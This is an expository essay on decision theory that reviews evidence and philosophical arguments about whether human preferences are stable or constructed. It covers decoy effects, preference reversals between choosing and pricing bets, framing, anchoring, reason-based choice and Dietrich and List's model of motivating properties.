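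The full model describes a person choosing among bets. A bet's expected value is its probability of winning multiplied by the prize, but the chooser calculates this with random error. She also compares the bets one feature at a time, noting for instance that one has a higher probability but a lower prize than another. These comparisons are easier, so they contain less error. She combines both kinds of information with what she knows about bets in general and picks the bet with the highest estimated value. In simulations, Howes and colleagues found that choosers who used both kinds of information earned more than those who relied on calculation alone. These choosers also showed the attraction, compromise and similarity effects. The attraction effect disappeared when the choosers calculated without error.

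Howes and colleagues tested the model on an experiment by Douglas Wedell. In one of his problems, people chose between an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, each worth about $10 on average. A third bet served as a decoy. The first version of the decoy was a 78% chance of $10, worse than the first bet in both respects, and the second was a 62% chance of $13, worse than the second bet in both. In about 20% of cases, people chose the first bet with the first decoy and the second bet with the second decoy. After Howes and colleagues adjusted three parameters, the model reproduced Wedell's results with an average error of 1.2 percentage points. It also matched his control condition, in which both main bets offered a larger prize than the decoy and people showed no such pattern. When the researchers fitted the parameters only to how often people switched the other way, the model still predicted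 the effect in the right conditions but overestimated its size.

The model does less well with phantom decoys, which are options that people can see but can't have. A phantom is better than the target, so the model predicts it will draw choices away from the target. One study of bets found this, but in the first experiment of a study of consumer goods, most phantoms increased choices of the target. In the second, 79 of 262 participants consistently went against the prediction and 27 consistently followed it. Another experiment found that a phantom increased choices of the target when people knew in advance that the phantom was unavailable, and reduced them when people found out only after choosing. Howes and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no straightforward way to treat these two cases differently.

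More basically, the step from 1/2 to 2/3 assumes that the decoy turned up by chance. If an estate agent deliberately picks a flat slightly worse than A, then A was bound to beat it, and the chance that A is better than B is still 1/2. Experimenters and shops often choose decoys this way, so the rule may serve people well in general but mislead them in the settings where researchers study it. Even so, the argument is a strong reply to anyone who takes the attraction effect as proof that people have no fixed values, because someone with fixed values who has to estimate them would show the effect too.

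### How finely to describe an outcome

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome examined a different defence, that the options only seem to be the same. In his example, a man called Maurice chooses a trip to Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and chooses staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But when the choice is between home and mountaineering, he chooses mountaineering because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. His preferences seem to run in a circle, which breaks the requirement of transitivity.

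Maurice can answer that there are two ways of staying at home. If he stays at home when the alternative was Rome, he has done nothing cowardly. If he stays at home when the alternative was the mountains, he has. His full ranking is then:

1. home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having turned down the mountains.

This ranking is consistent and predicts all three of his choices. But as with Erna and the last apple, redescription needs some limit, or nobody would ever count as inconsistent.

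Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that justifies preferring one to the other. Cowardice might well justify a preference, so Maurice can treat staying at home as two different outcomes. A renter swayed by a decoy can't make the same argument. Living in flat A is the same whether or not an agent once showed her a worse flat, so "A, having turned down the decoy" is not a separate outcome, and her preferences are still inconsistent unless she learned something from the decoy.

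A drawback of this solution is that we must decide which preferences are reasonable before we can decide whether someone is consistent, and people disagree about which are reasonable. Broome accepted this consequence and used it against the view, which philosophers associate with David Hume, that reason requires our preferences to be consistent but does not otherwise limit what we prefer.

Broome's rule also seems too strict for explaining choices, because people have stable preferences about things that don't justify any preference, as when a hotel guest always refuses room 13. To explain someone's choices, we need to know whether he cares about a difference, regardless of whether he should. Maurice never has to choose between the two ways of staying at home, so we can't find out by offering him that choice. But if he cares about cowardice, he should prefer that nobody invite him to the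 mountains, and he might avoid a friend who is likely to ask. If he is just as happy to be asked, we have reason to doubt that a concern about cowardice explains his choices.

### Preferences that people discover with practice

The economist Charles Plott made a more modest claim in 1996. His discovered preference hypothesis holds that people have consistent preferences but don't at first know what they are or how to act on them. Beginners choose impulsively. With practice, feedback and something at stake, their choices become more systematic, and eventually they take into account that other people are choosing sensibly. Plott could therefore accept that many people in experiments rank two bets one way when they choose between them and the other way when they set prices, but he would expect the conflict to fade with experience.

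Evidence that such conflicts fade would not be enough to support this view, because people might be either discovering a preference they already had or settling on a consistent rule that they didn't have before. To tell these apart, an experimenter could give similar groups of people different, arbitrary starting prices for an unfamiliar good and then let them all practise valuing it. If people are discovering preferences, the groups should end up with similar valuations. If each group instead becomes consistent around a value close to its own starting price, practice has produced the preference.

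The hypothesis also applies to a limited range of choices. People can practise choosing lunch, but most choose a career or a house only a few times. If preferences appear only after practice, an observer can't learn much about people's preferences from these choices, even though such choices are among the most important people make.

### What would count against stable preferences

Defenders of stable preferences can always suggest that some unobserved fact changed between one choice and the next. If they do this regardless of the evidence, the view becomes true by definition. To avoid this, they need to say which changes they rely on, so that researchers can measure or remove those changes.

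The effect of information is the easiest to remove. An online discussion, *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?*, includes a suggestion to show people every option before offering them a menu of only some. An experimenter could also let participants watch as dice decide which options stay on the menu. Participants could then infer nothing from the menu about the quality of the options or what other people want. They would also have compared all the options already, so a decoy would help them estimate values no more if it stayed on the menu than if it was removed. If their choices still depended on which options remained, neither inference nor the model of Howes and colleagues could explain it. A defender of stable preferences could still say that people care about what they turn down, but would need to show this in some other choice, as with Maurice.

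Some economists now expect choices to shift even when the context gives people no relevant information. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2026) propose that people classify a new problem with similar ones they have solved before, and that this classification determines which features of the options they attend to. Irrelevant details of the context can change the classification, and therefore the choice.

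## The view that preferences are constructed when they are asked for

If people have a stable ranking of options, the way they are asked about it shouldn't change it. A renter who prefers flat A to flat B should choose A over B and be willing to pay more for A. Researchers call this requirement procedure invariance. Measurements of weight meet it, since the same stone turns out heavier whether we compare two stones on a balance or weigh them one at a time. In experiments that began in the late 1960s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that preferences often violate it.

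Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, concludes that people often have no ranking to report and form one when they have to answer. He illustrates this with a joke about baseball umpires, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. An umpire who calls pitches as he sees them is like someone who has a preference and reports it imperfectly. Another umpire says, "They ain't nothing till I call them", and Slovic thinks many preferences are like that. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson developed a similar view, that people have several ways of making a decision and the task affects which one they use.

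### Choosing between two bets and pricing them

In 1968, Lichtenstein and Slovic noticed that people's choices between bets depended mainly on the chances of winning and losing, whereas the prices they put on bets depended mainly on the sums of money. It should then be possible to find two bets such that someone chooses one but puts a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs such as:

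- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The safe bet is worth $3.95 on average and the long shot $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students imagined playing such bets. They chose one from each pair, and about an hour later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the safe bet about half the time. But 127 of them (73%) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Students who reversed had rated their preference for the safe bet just as strong as consistent students had, so they were not nearly indifferent between the bets when they chose.

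In the second experiment, people named buying prices, the most they would pay to play, and reversals became less common. People tend to name lower prices as buyers than as sellers, particularly for long shots. In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money. They made every choice and set every price three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. Six still priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five sometimes did.

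Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the study on the floor of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas and published the results in 1973. In one pair of bets, the safe bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Each bet was worth 9 chips on average, at 25 cents a chip. Slovic reports that gamblers chose the two about equally often, but 88% put a higher price on the long shot, as did 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet. For this pair, knowing which bet someone had chosen was almost no help in predicting which one they would price higher.

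Anyone who reverses in this way can lose money without playing a bet. Suppose a woman prefers the safe bet but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $9. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for $9, exchange it for the safe bet, which she likes better, and buy that back for $4. She is now $5 poorer and holds neither bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed the 11 students who had reversed in the third experiment and urged them to reconsider. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after the experimenter explained how they could lose money, and two insisted that their answers were right. Lichtenstein and Slovic did not conclude that people who reverse are irrational, because rough methods save effort and situations outside the laboratory are rarely designed to exploit them.

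### Attempts to remove the effect

Preference reversals mattered more to economists, whose theories assume that choices and prices express the same preferences. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott, who later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed 13 criticisms and possible explanations, including that people behave oddly when they know the experimenters are psychologists. They offered real incentives, let participants say they were indifferent, and controlled for the order of the tasks and for what participants had already won. They were surprised to find that participants still reversed their preferences.

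Experimenters generally reward honest prices with a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. Collins and James (2015) note that studies of reversals usually compare its selling version with a straight choice. The owner of a bet names a price, and a random draw then produces an offer. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells and receives the offer; otherwise she plays the bet. She does best to name exactly what the bet is worth to her, because with a higher price she may miss an offer she would rather have taken, and with a lower one she may have to sell for less than the bet is worth to her.

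Later attempts to eliminate preference reversals also failed at first. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the stakes in 1982, and Reilly put the money on the desk in front of participants. Reversals became somewhat rarer in Reilly's study but did not disappear. According to Slovic, two later teams (Chu and Chu; Cox and Grether) eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, though Collins and James say only that Cox and Grether reduced them. The penalties may have taught people to be consistent without revealing a preference they already had.

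### Circular preferences or mismatched prices

A reversal could arise in two ways. The woman who prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $9 might really be indifferent between each bet and its price. Her preferences would then be circular, because she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, is indifferent between the long shot and $9, prefers $9 to $4, and is indifferent between $4 and the safe bet. Alternatively, her prices might not match her choices. For example, she might choose $6 over the long shot despite having just priced it at $9.

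Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these possibilities in 1990. They also asked people to choose between each bet and a sum of cash. They then analyzed the reversals in which the cash fell between the person's two prices, as $6 does here.

| Cash or long shot? | Cash or safe bet? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | Cash | Circular preferences | 10% |
| Cash | Cash | Price of the long shot too high | Nearly two-thirds |
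| Long shot | Safe bet | Price of the safe bet too low | About a quarter, with the row below |
| Cash | Safe bet | Both prices wrong | Included in the row above |

"Too high" here means only higher than the person's own choices imply, and the choices might be the mistake. But the result counts against theories, proposed by some economists in the 1980s, that explain reversals by allowing a person to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Those theories could account for only a tenth of the reversals. In the rest, people's answers depended on whether they were choosing or pricing.

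### Why the form of the answer matters

Lichtenstein and Slovic's first explanation was that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, but not far enough. Suppose someone makes only 60% of the adjustment needed to reach a bet's average value. For the safe bet, she needs to come down from $4.00 to $3.95 and stops at $3.97, which hardly matters. For the long shot, she needs to come down from $16.00 to $3.94 and stops at $8.76. When she chooses between the two bets, she can compare their chances and prizes directly, so she has no such starting point.

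Slovic, Griffin and Tversky offered a more general explanation in 1990, which they called scale compatibility. An attribute has more weight in a judgement when people must answer in its units. When people price a bet, the prize is already in dollars, but they must translate the probability of winning into dollars, which takes effort and introduces error. Being asked for a price may also draw attention to the money.

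We can illustrate this with made-up scores out of 10. The safe bet scores 9 for its chance of winning and 2 for its prize, and the long shot scores 2 and 8. If the prize has a weight of 0.4 when people choose and 0.6 when they set prices, the totals are:

| Task | Safe bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 |
| Pricing | 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.8 | 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.6 |

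The bets and the scores are the same in both rows, but a modest change in the weights reverses the ranking.

This account predicts fewer reversals when the prizes aren't sums of money. When Slovic, Griffin and Tversky offered prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The account also predicts reversals when there is no risk. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman asked people about $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash price on the later one. Schkade and Johnson found in 1989 that people who reversed spent a larger share of their time looking at payoffs when setting prices than when choosing, while people who didn't reverse showed little difference.

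24% is still a lot of reversals, so scale compatibility probably isn't the whole explanation. Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic proposed another cause in 1988, that when people choose, they favour the option that is better on the most important attribute. They described two road safety programmes, one that would reduce annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million and another that would reduce them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. When people chose between them, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same figures with one missing and filled it in so that the programmes were equally good. If someone said that the more effective programme would have to cost $30 million, we can infer that at $55 million she would choose the cheaper one. Only 4% of the choices inferred in this way favoured the programme that saved more lives. People who choose that programme can easily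 justify it by the lives it saves, whereas people filling in the missing number have to decide how much money a life is worth.

This matters for governments that use surveys to value the environment in money. In a 1993 study, Irwin and colleagues asked people to compare cleaner air with a better computer, and 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. An official who relied on the prices would rank the two improvements differently from one who relied on the choices.

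### Wording, comparisons and starting numbers

A stable ranking also shouldn't depend on how someone describes the options. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. In one version, 72% preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600. The other version described the certain programme as one in which 400 people would die, and only 22% preferred it. The programmes were the same in both versions, since saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die. Different people read each version, but if the two groups were alike, at least half of them would have answered differently had they read the other one. The Many Labs project repeated the experiment in 2014 with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the effect again, at roughly half its original size. Some philosophers argue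 that such responses to wording can be reasonable.

In a 1996 study, Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries, shown either together or separately. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered an average of $27 for the larger one and $19 for the smaller, but people who saw only one offered $20 for the larger and $24 for the smaller. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see another. This reversal fits the constructed view, but a defender of stable preferences can also explain it, because the second dictionary gives people information about the first, as the frog legs did about the restaurant.

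An effect of a number that carries no information is harder to explain away. In a study published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked business students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price. The students said whether they would pay that price for each of several goods, and then gave the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered about $16. Yet students in both groups generally valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness", because the general level of the prices was arbitrary but their order made sense.

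In another of their experiments, people considered an arbitrary sum and then named the payment they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise. They demanded more for longer noises, but those who had first considered a higher sum demanded more throughout, and the gap did not close as they gained experience of the noise. This experiment is close to the test of the discovered preference hypothesis described earlier, and its result counts against the hypothesis.

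Later results are mixed. In 2010, Bergman and colleagues found a smaller effect of arbitrary numbers. In 2012, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found little or no effect on how people priced ordinary goods and lotteries. When Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment in 2014, they found a much smaller effect than the original, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. Arbitrary numbers may affect valuations in some settings, but there isn't good reason to expect them to triple what people will pay for a keyboard.

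### How far construction goes

Slovic's claim that people construct their preferences is about important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar decisions, such as those about jobs, homes and surgery. He doesn't extend it to every preference. In *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) argue that people often don't have well-defined preferences in advance because they can process only so much information. People may simplify a decision by ignoring what the options have in common, or small differences between them. They may also think of further considerations in favour of one option until the choice looks easy.

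In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argues that researchers have exaggerated the role of construction. He grants that it often matters, but thinks much of the evidence reflects how hard people find it to judge options in absolute terms, so that they rely on whatever comparison is available. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his paper, summarizes him as arguing that experimenters have often chosen methods that make large effects likely, at the expense of realism. Simonson holds that people also have inherent preferences, which are stable dispositions to like or dislike certain things, including things that don't exist yet. For example, someone may be disposed to like a firm pillow before ever trying one. She will find out whether she likes a pillow labeled "medium" when she sleeps on it, because the label won't tell her much.

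*Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, objects that his notion of an inherent preference is unclear and that construction is compatible with stability. The second point seems right, since a person who always builds her preference in the same way from the same materials will give the same answer every time. The reply also points out that context can influence how much people enjoy something, as well as how much they expect to enjoy it, so trying the pillow wouldn't necessarily reveal a preference that was there beforehand.

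Experience with the options doesn't always stop context from affecting choices either. In *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, Liu and Trueblood had online workers choose between simple jobs, such as counting shapes in three displays of 16 or in four displays of 12. In some parts of the experiment, the workers had to do the job they chose, so they could learn what they liked. Added options still affected their choices, though in the opposite direction from usual. Liu and Trueblood suggest that the workers learned how much each attribute mattered to them but still compared the jobs with one another.

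Market experience may do more. In a 2003 study, John List gave people at a sports card show one of two items of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. If the item they happened to receive made no difference to their preferences, about half should have swapped. Nearly half the professional dealers did, but fewer than a quarter of the ordinary visitors. Dealers might have been less attached to their possessions to begin with, but List later gave randomly chosen people trading experience and found that it reduced their reluctance to swap. This reluctance is a different anomaly from the conflict between choosing and pricing, so the results don't show that experienced traders have fixed rankings in general.

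People may also have stable preferences that underlie the ones they construct. While choosing between complex options, people give more weight to the features that favour the option they are about to choose. When experimenters repeated the task with the same people six to eight weeks later, the weights had returned almost to their starting values, and they shifted again during the second decision.

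### What a fixed ranking with random error cannot explain

A defender of stable preferences can say that people have one ranking and sometimes make mistakes in reporting it. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple version of this idea. Suppose a person truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and makes mistakes at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. In their first experiment, the answers fell into these proportions:

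| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | a = 0.085 | b = 0.425 |
| Chose the long shot | c = 0.031 | d = 0.459 |

The error rates cancel out of the equations, leaving

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)) ≈ 0.29.

But p(1 − p) can never exceed 0.25, its value when p is one-half, so no value of p fits. If p were one-half and the excess were due to chance, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, but one occurred 42.5% of the time and the other 3.1%.

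The model assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a pricing mistake is equally likely whichever bet a person values more. The price someone sets for the safe bet can hardly go above $4, the most it pays, while the price for the long shot could go as high as $16. Someone who values both at about $3.95 and sets prices carelessly would usually price the long shot higher. Lopsided errors could therefore produce reversals mainly in one direction, even if the person's ranking of the bets never changed. Collins and James argue that random choice and the method of asking together explain reversals.

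An experiment by Slovic from 1975 is harder to explain by error. He had people adjust pairs of options until they judged the two equally good. For example, they might set one typist's speed so that she was as good as a slower but more accurate typist. In a later session, he asked them to choose between the options. If they had a fixed ranking and made random mistakes, they should have split about evenly between options they had rated as equal. Instead, they tended to choose the option that was better on the more important attribute, such as the more accurate typist. The constructed view predicts this, because people weigh that attribute differently when choosing than when adjusting.

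Even this result could occur if people had a preference and one of the two methods distorted it. Goldstein and Einhorn proposed in 1987 that people have a single subjective value for each bet and distort it when they translate it into a price or a rating. Slovic replies that their model allows for reversals but doesn't predict the range of compatibility effects that experimenters have found. Showing that one method reveals what people really prefer would require evidence from outside both methods, such as which typist the employer is happier with a year later.

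## The view that context decides which reasons motivate

If people construct a preference when someone asks for it, they may construct it from reasons, such as how a dish tastes or how healthy it is. On this view, they always give the same reasons the same weight, and the context only determines which reasons affect the decision. A diner may think that health matters more than sweetness both on Monday, when he refuses dessert, and on Tuesday, when he takes it. But on Tuesday the dessert trolley came past, and his health didn't affect his decision. His desire for dessert need not have grown, because the motive that usually outweighs it was missing.

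### The polite guest

The economist Amartya Sen described choices that change with the menu even though the chooser's tastes stay the same. A dinner guest wants as much cake as she can get, but she thinks it rude to take the largest slice on offer. When the host offers a small slice and a medium one, she takes the small one. When there is also a large slice, she takes the medium one. This violates contraction consistency, which requires that an option chosen from a larger menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that includes it.

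The guest follows a single rule, which is to take the second-largest slice, and she could say in advance what she would take from any plate. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms. The guest's two choices would be inconsistent if her only aim were to get as much cake as possible.

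As with Broome's Maurice, we could make her choices consistent by treating "the medium slice when it is the largest" as a separate option. This supports Sen's point, because we need to know about her manners to see that the new description is right.

Manners can also affect a choice when the menu stays the same. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen imagined someone at a garden party who would be delighted if the host put her in the most comfortable chair, but who won't rush to take it herself. She would end up in the same chair either way, but she cares how she gets it.

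Sen's visitor, who stays for tea but goes home when the friend offers tea or cocaine, is a different case. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain the visitor's behaviour by a fixed ranking of outcomes:

1. tea in a house without cocaine
2. going home
3. tea in a house where people take cocaine
4. cocaine.

When the friend offers only tea, staying could lead to the first or third outcome, and the visitor takes that risk and stays. The offer of cocaine rules out the first outcome, so going home is best.

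Information explains the visitor's choices but not the guest's, as we can see by taking the extra option away again. The visitor still goes home if the cocaine has run out, just as the man in the restaurant still orders steak if the frog legs have run out. But if someone else takes the large slice of cake, the guest goes back to the small one.

Bossert and Suzumura explain the guest's choices with a fixed preference and a norm. She prefers larger slices, but the norm rules out the largest slice on each menu, and she takes the largest one left. In their model, a norm removes options before the person compares them, so she doesn't weigh it against other reasons, such as hunger.

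### A fixed ranking of reasons

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from*, propose a model in which people weigh such reasons against one another. It starts from the properties of options, such as being sweet or being healthy. At any time, only some of these properties motivate the person, and they form a set M. The person also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties and stays the same when M changes. The person's preferences follow from the two together:

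x is at least as good as y in state M if and only if {properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}.

In their example, the properties are sweet and healthy, and the weighing relation is

{sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > { }.

The last combination is empty and represents a cake with no motivating properties. Suppose our diner has this weighing relation and is choosing between a sweet, unhealthy cake and a healthy cake that isn't sweet.

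| What motivates him | How he sees the sweet cake | How he sees the healthy cake | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | {sweet} | {healthy} | Healthy cake |
| Sweetness only | {sweet} | { } | Sweet cake |
| Health only | { } | {healthy} | Healthy cake |
| Neither | { } | { } | Either |

A person who always ranks health above sweetness still takes a sweet cake in a context where health doesn't motivate him. An observer who inferred the strength of his motives from that choice would wrongly conclude that he ranks sweetness above health.

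Dietrich and List identify two conditions that such a person's preferences must meet. First, the person must be indifferent between options whose motivating properties are the same. Second, when a new property starts to motivate the person, the preference between two options that both lack it must not change. For example, a diner who starts to care about sweetness shouldn't change his mind about two cakes that aren't sweet. Dietrich and List prove that preferences meet both conditions exactly when a single weighing relation underlies them. They prove this on the assumption that whenever two sets of properties could each motivate the person, the properties they share could do so on their own.

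Dietrich and List argue that new information can't explain why people sometimes guard against their own future choices, though a defender of stable preferences might use it to explain the diner's case. A man trying to give up alcohol may stay out of a bar because he expects the attractions of wine to motivate him once he is inside. If he thought that only new information could change his preferences, he would have no reason to stay out, since he would expect any change to be for the better.

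### Two ways for context to matter

Explaining the polite guest's choice requires a property that depends on the menu, because a slice can be the largest on one plate but not on another. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) therefore allows properties that relate an option to its context, and properties of the context alone, such as whether there is chocolate on the table. Besides the menu, the context can include background music or whether the person is sober.

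Suppose the guest cares about the size of a slice and about whether it is "modest", meaning that it isn't the largest on offer. Her weighing relation puts every modest slice above every immodest one, and otherwise favours size:

{medium, modest} > {small, modest} > {large} > {medium} > {small}.

| Menu | Small slice | Medium slice | Large slice | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and medium | {small, modest} | {medium} | Not offered | Small |
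| Small, medium and large | {small, modest} | {medium, modest} | {large} | Medium |

The same properties motivate her on both occasions, but the medium slice gains one of them, modesty, when the large slice is added. Dietrich and List call this context-relatedness. They use context-variance for cases where the set of motivating properties changes.

Their character Weak-willed William shows both. He thinks it polite to leave the last fruit of each kind, and normally he would rather take a small fruit politely than a big one rudely. From a basket of two small apples and one big banana, he takes an apple. Someone then adds a small pear covered in chocolate. The smell makes him forget his manners, so only size motivates him. He takes the banana, although his weighing relation hasn't changed.

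Dietrich and List suggest that context-relatedness often reflects sophisticated reasoning, such as following a norm, while context-variance often reflects the limits of a person's rationality. They treat the effect of wording in the 1981 disease experiment as context-variance, because "saved" and "die" make different properties motivate people.

But we may not be able to tell from choices alone which kind is at work. Among the flats from the first section, only flat A beats the decoy outright. A renter might always care about how many of the other flats each flat beats outright. Or "better than the decoy" might become a motivating property only when the decoy is present. Both versions predict that every such renter will choose A, but in the worked example many still chose B. To predict choice shares, the model needs a further assumption about how people differ or make mistakes.

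### Choosing, rejecting and looking for reasons

Dietrich and List's model builds on work in psychology. In *Reason-Based Choice* (1993), Eldar Shafir, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky proposed that people facing a hard choice look for reasons to resolve it and justify what they do. One of their examples came from a 1992 study by Tversky and Shafir. Students imagined that they had just taken a difficult exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. When they had passed in the scenario, 54% bought the holiday, and when they had failed, 57% did. When they didn't yet know the result, only 32% bought it, and 61% paid $5 to postpone the decision until they knew.

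Most students apparently wanted the holiday whatever the result, so paying to find out seems odd. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky suggest that students who knew they had passed could go to celebrate and those who knew they had failed could go to recover, but those who didn't know their result had no definite reason to go. Ziano and colleagues replicated the effect with this problem in 2021.

Shafir (1993) looked for a similar effect by changing the task. He asked people to imagine deciding a custody case between two parents. Parent A was average in every respect. There was more to say both for and against Parent B, who had a very close relationship with the child and a good income, but also a lot of work travel and minor health problems. When Shafir asked which parent should get custody, 64% chose Parent B. When he asked which parent should be denied custody, 55% also chose Parent B. If rejecting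 were the opposite of choosing, the two figures would add up to 100%, not 119%.

Shafir argued that people look for reasons in favour of an option when they choose and reasons against it when they reject, so an option with many of both can be chosen in one task and rejected in the other. In Dietrich and List's terms, the task would determine which properties motivate.

The effect has not replicated well. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated Shafir's eight problems with 1,026 people and found no consistent support for it. FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, also lists a failed replication by Many Labs 2, a large collaborative project that found a small effect in the opposite direction in 2018.

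A reply, *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later* (2024), argues that some of the original features are no longer good or bad in the way they were in 1993. With updated features, it reports a full replication of the original findings. Updating the features is reasonable because the hypothesis is about good and bad features in general. But researchers who can choose new features after a failure have more room to find a positive result, so an independent test of the updated problems would be more convincing.

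Ganzach (2025), in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, compares the two studies and favours another explanation, which Douglas Wedell proposed in 1997. Wedell argued that people feel more need to justify choosing something than rejecting something, so they exaggerate the differences between the options when they choose. Suppose 40% of people reject an option and 60% keep it. If exaggeration raises the share who pick it to 70% when people are asked to choose, the choice and rejection rates add up to 110%. If 60% reject it and 40% keep it, exaggeration might lower the share who pick it to 30%, and the rates would add up to 90%.

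Wedell's account can therefore explain effects in both directions, depending on which option people like better overall, whereas Shafir's predicts that the rates of choosing and rejecting the option with more good and bad features will total more than 100%. If Wedell is right, the task changes how much a difference between the options counts, but not whether people attend to reasons for or against. The experiment would then be poor evidence that context selects reasons.

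### Whether it can be rational to value one outcome in two ways

In *Frame It Again* (2020), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that it can be rational to value an outcome differently under two descriptions, even for someone who knows that both describe the same thing. Most theorists regard this as a mistake.

His leading example is Agamemnon, the Greek king in Aeschylus's play. The goddess Artemis won't let Agamemnon's fleet sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter. He would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, but he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act, so he ranks that act both above and below failing his ships and people.

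Bermúdez thinks these preferences can be rational because each description brings out something that matters. Agamemnon would ignore what he owed his daughter if he thought of the sacrifice only as obedience, and what he owed his men if he thought of it only as murder. Bermúdez also doubts that there is always a neutral description that would let a person consider everything at once.

A critic can answer that neither preference is Agamemnon's overall preference. Each is based on only some of his reasons, like preferring one flat to another when comparing only the rent. He prefers the sacrifice when he considers it as an act of obedience, and prefers to abandon the voyage when he considers the choice as a father. If he can't weigh the two considerations together, he has no overall preference yet.

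The critic's answer seems better as an account of what Agamemnon prefers. He can only do one thing, and if he treated either of his two preferences as final, he would have to disregard a reason he accepts. But Bermúdez is right that it is not irrational to see an act under several descriptions and be moved by each. Someone deciding whether to move an elderly parent into a care home may do well to think of the move both as keeping the parent safe and as taking away the parent's independence, because either description alone would leave out something important.

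### Whether the model could fit any behaviour

If context can change which reasons motivate people, the model might be able to explain any choice, depending on which properties we allow.

The cake example has four menus with at least two slices: small and medium, small and large, medium and large, and all three. If a guest takes one slice from each menu, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible patterns of choice.

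| Properties allowed | Patterns the model can explain |
|---|---|
| The size of the slice | 6 of 24 |
| Size, and whether the slice is the largest on offer | 10 of 24 |
| Both of these, and whether there are three slices on offer | 24 of 24 |

With size alone, the model allows only the six patterns that come from a fixed ranking of the slices. The second row adds four more, including the polite guest's, and still rules out 14. For example, a guest covered by that row couldn't take the small slice over the large one when those are the only two, but take the large slice from all three. The large slice is the largest on both menus, so the guest would compare it with the small slice in the same terms each time. The third row rules out nothing, because the guest can now treat every slice differently when there are three. And it's plausible that people notice how many slices there are.

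Dietrich and List acknowledge that their model becomes empty if we allow too many properties. They show that it can explain any choices if we allow properties such as "being this option on this menu". They reply that the standard theory has the same weakness if we describe the options finely enough. Bossert and Suzumura's model has it too, since they place almost no limits on norms, and one could explain any choice by supposing a norm against everything the person didn't take.

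Dietrich and List do restrict the explanations we may give. If two contexts have the same context properties, the same properties must motivate the person in both. To explain why health stopped mattering to the diner on Tuesday, we have to point to some difference in the context, such as the trolley. He should then also ignore his health on other days when the trolley comes past and nothing else relevant has changed. Dietrich and List also show that modest assumptions can make the model testable. For instance, if at most three properties can motivate someone at once, each option either has or lacks each of them, so the person can distinguish at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 grades of option. Someone who strictly ranked nine cakes in a single context would refute that assumption.

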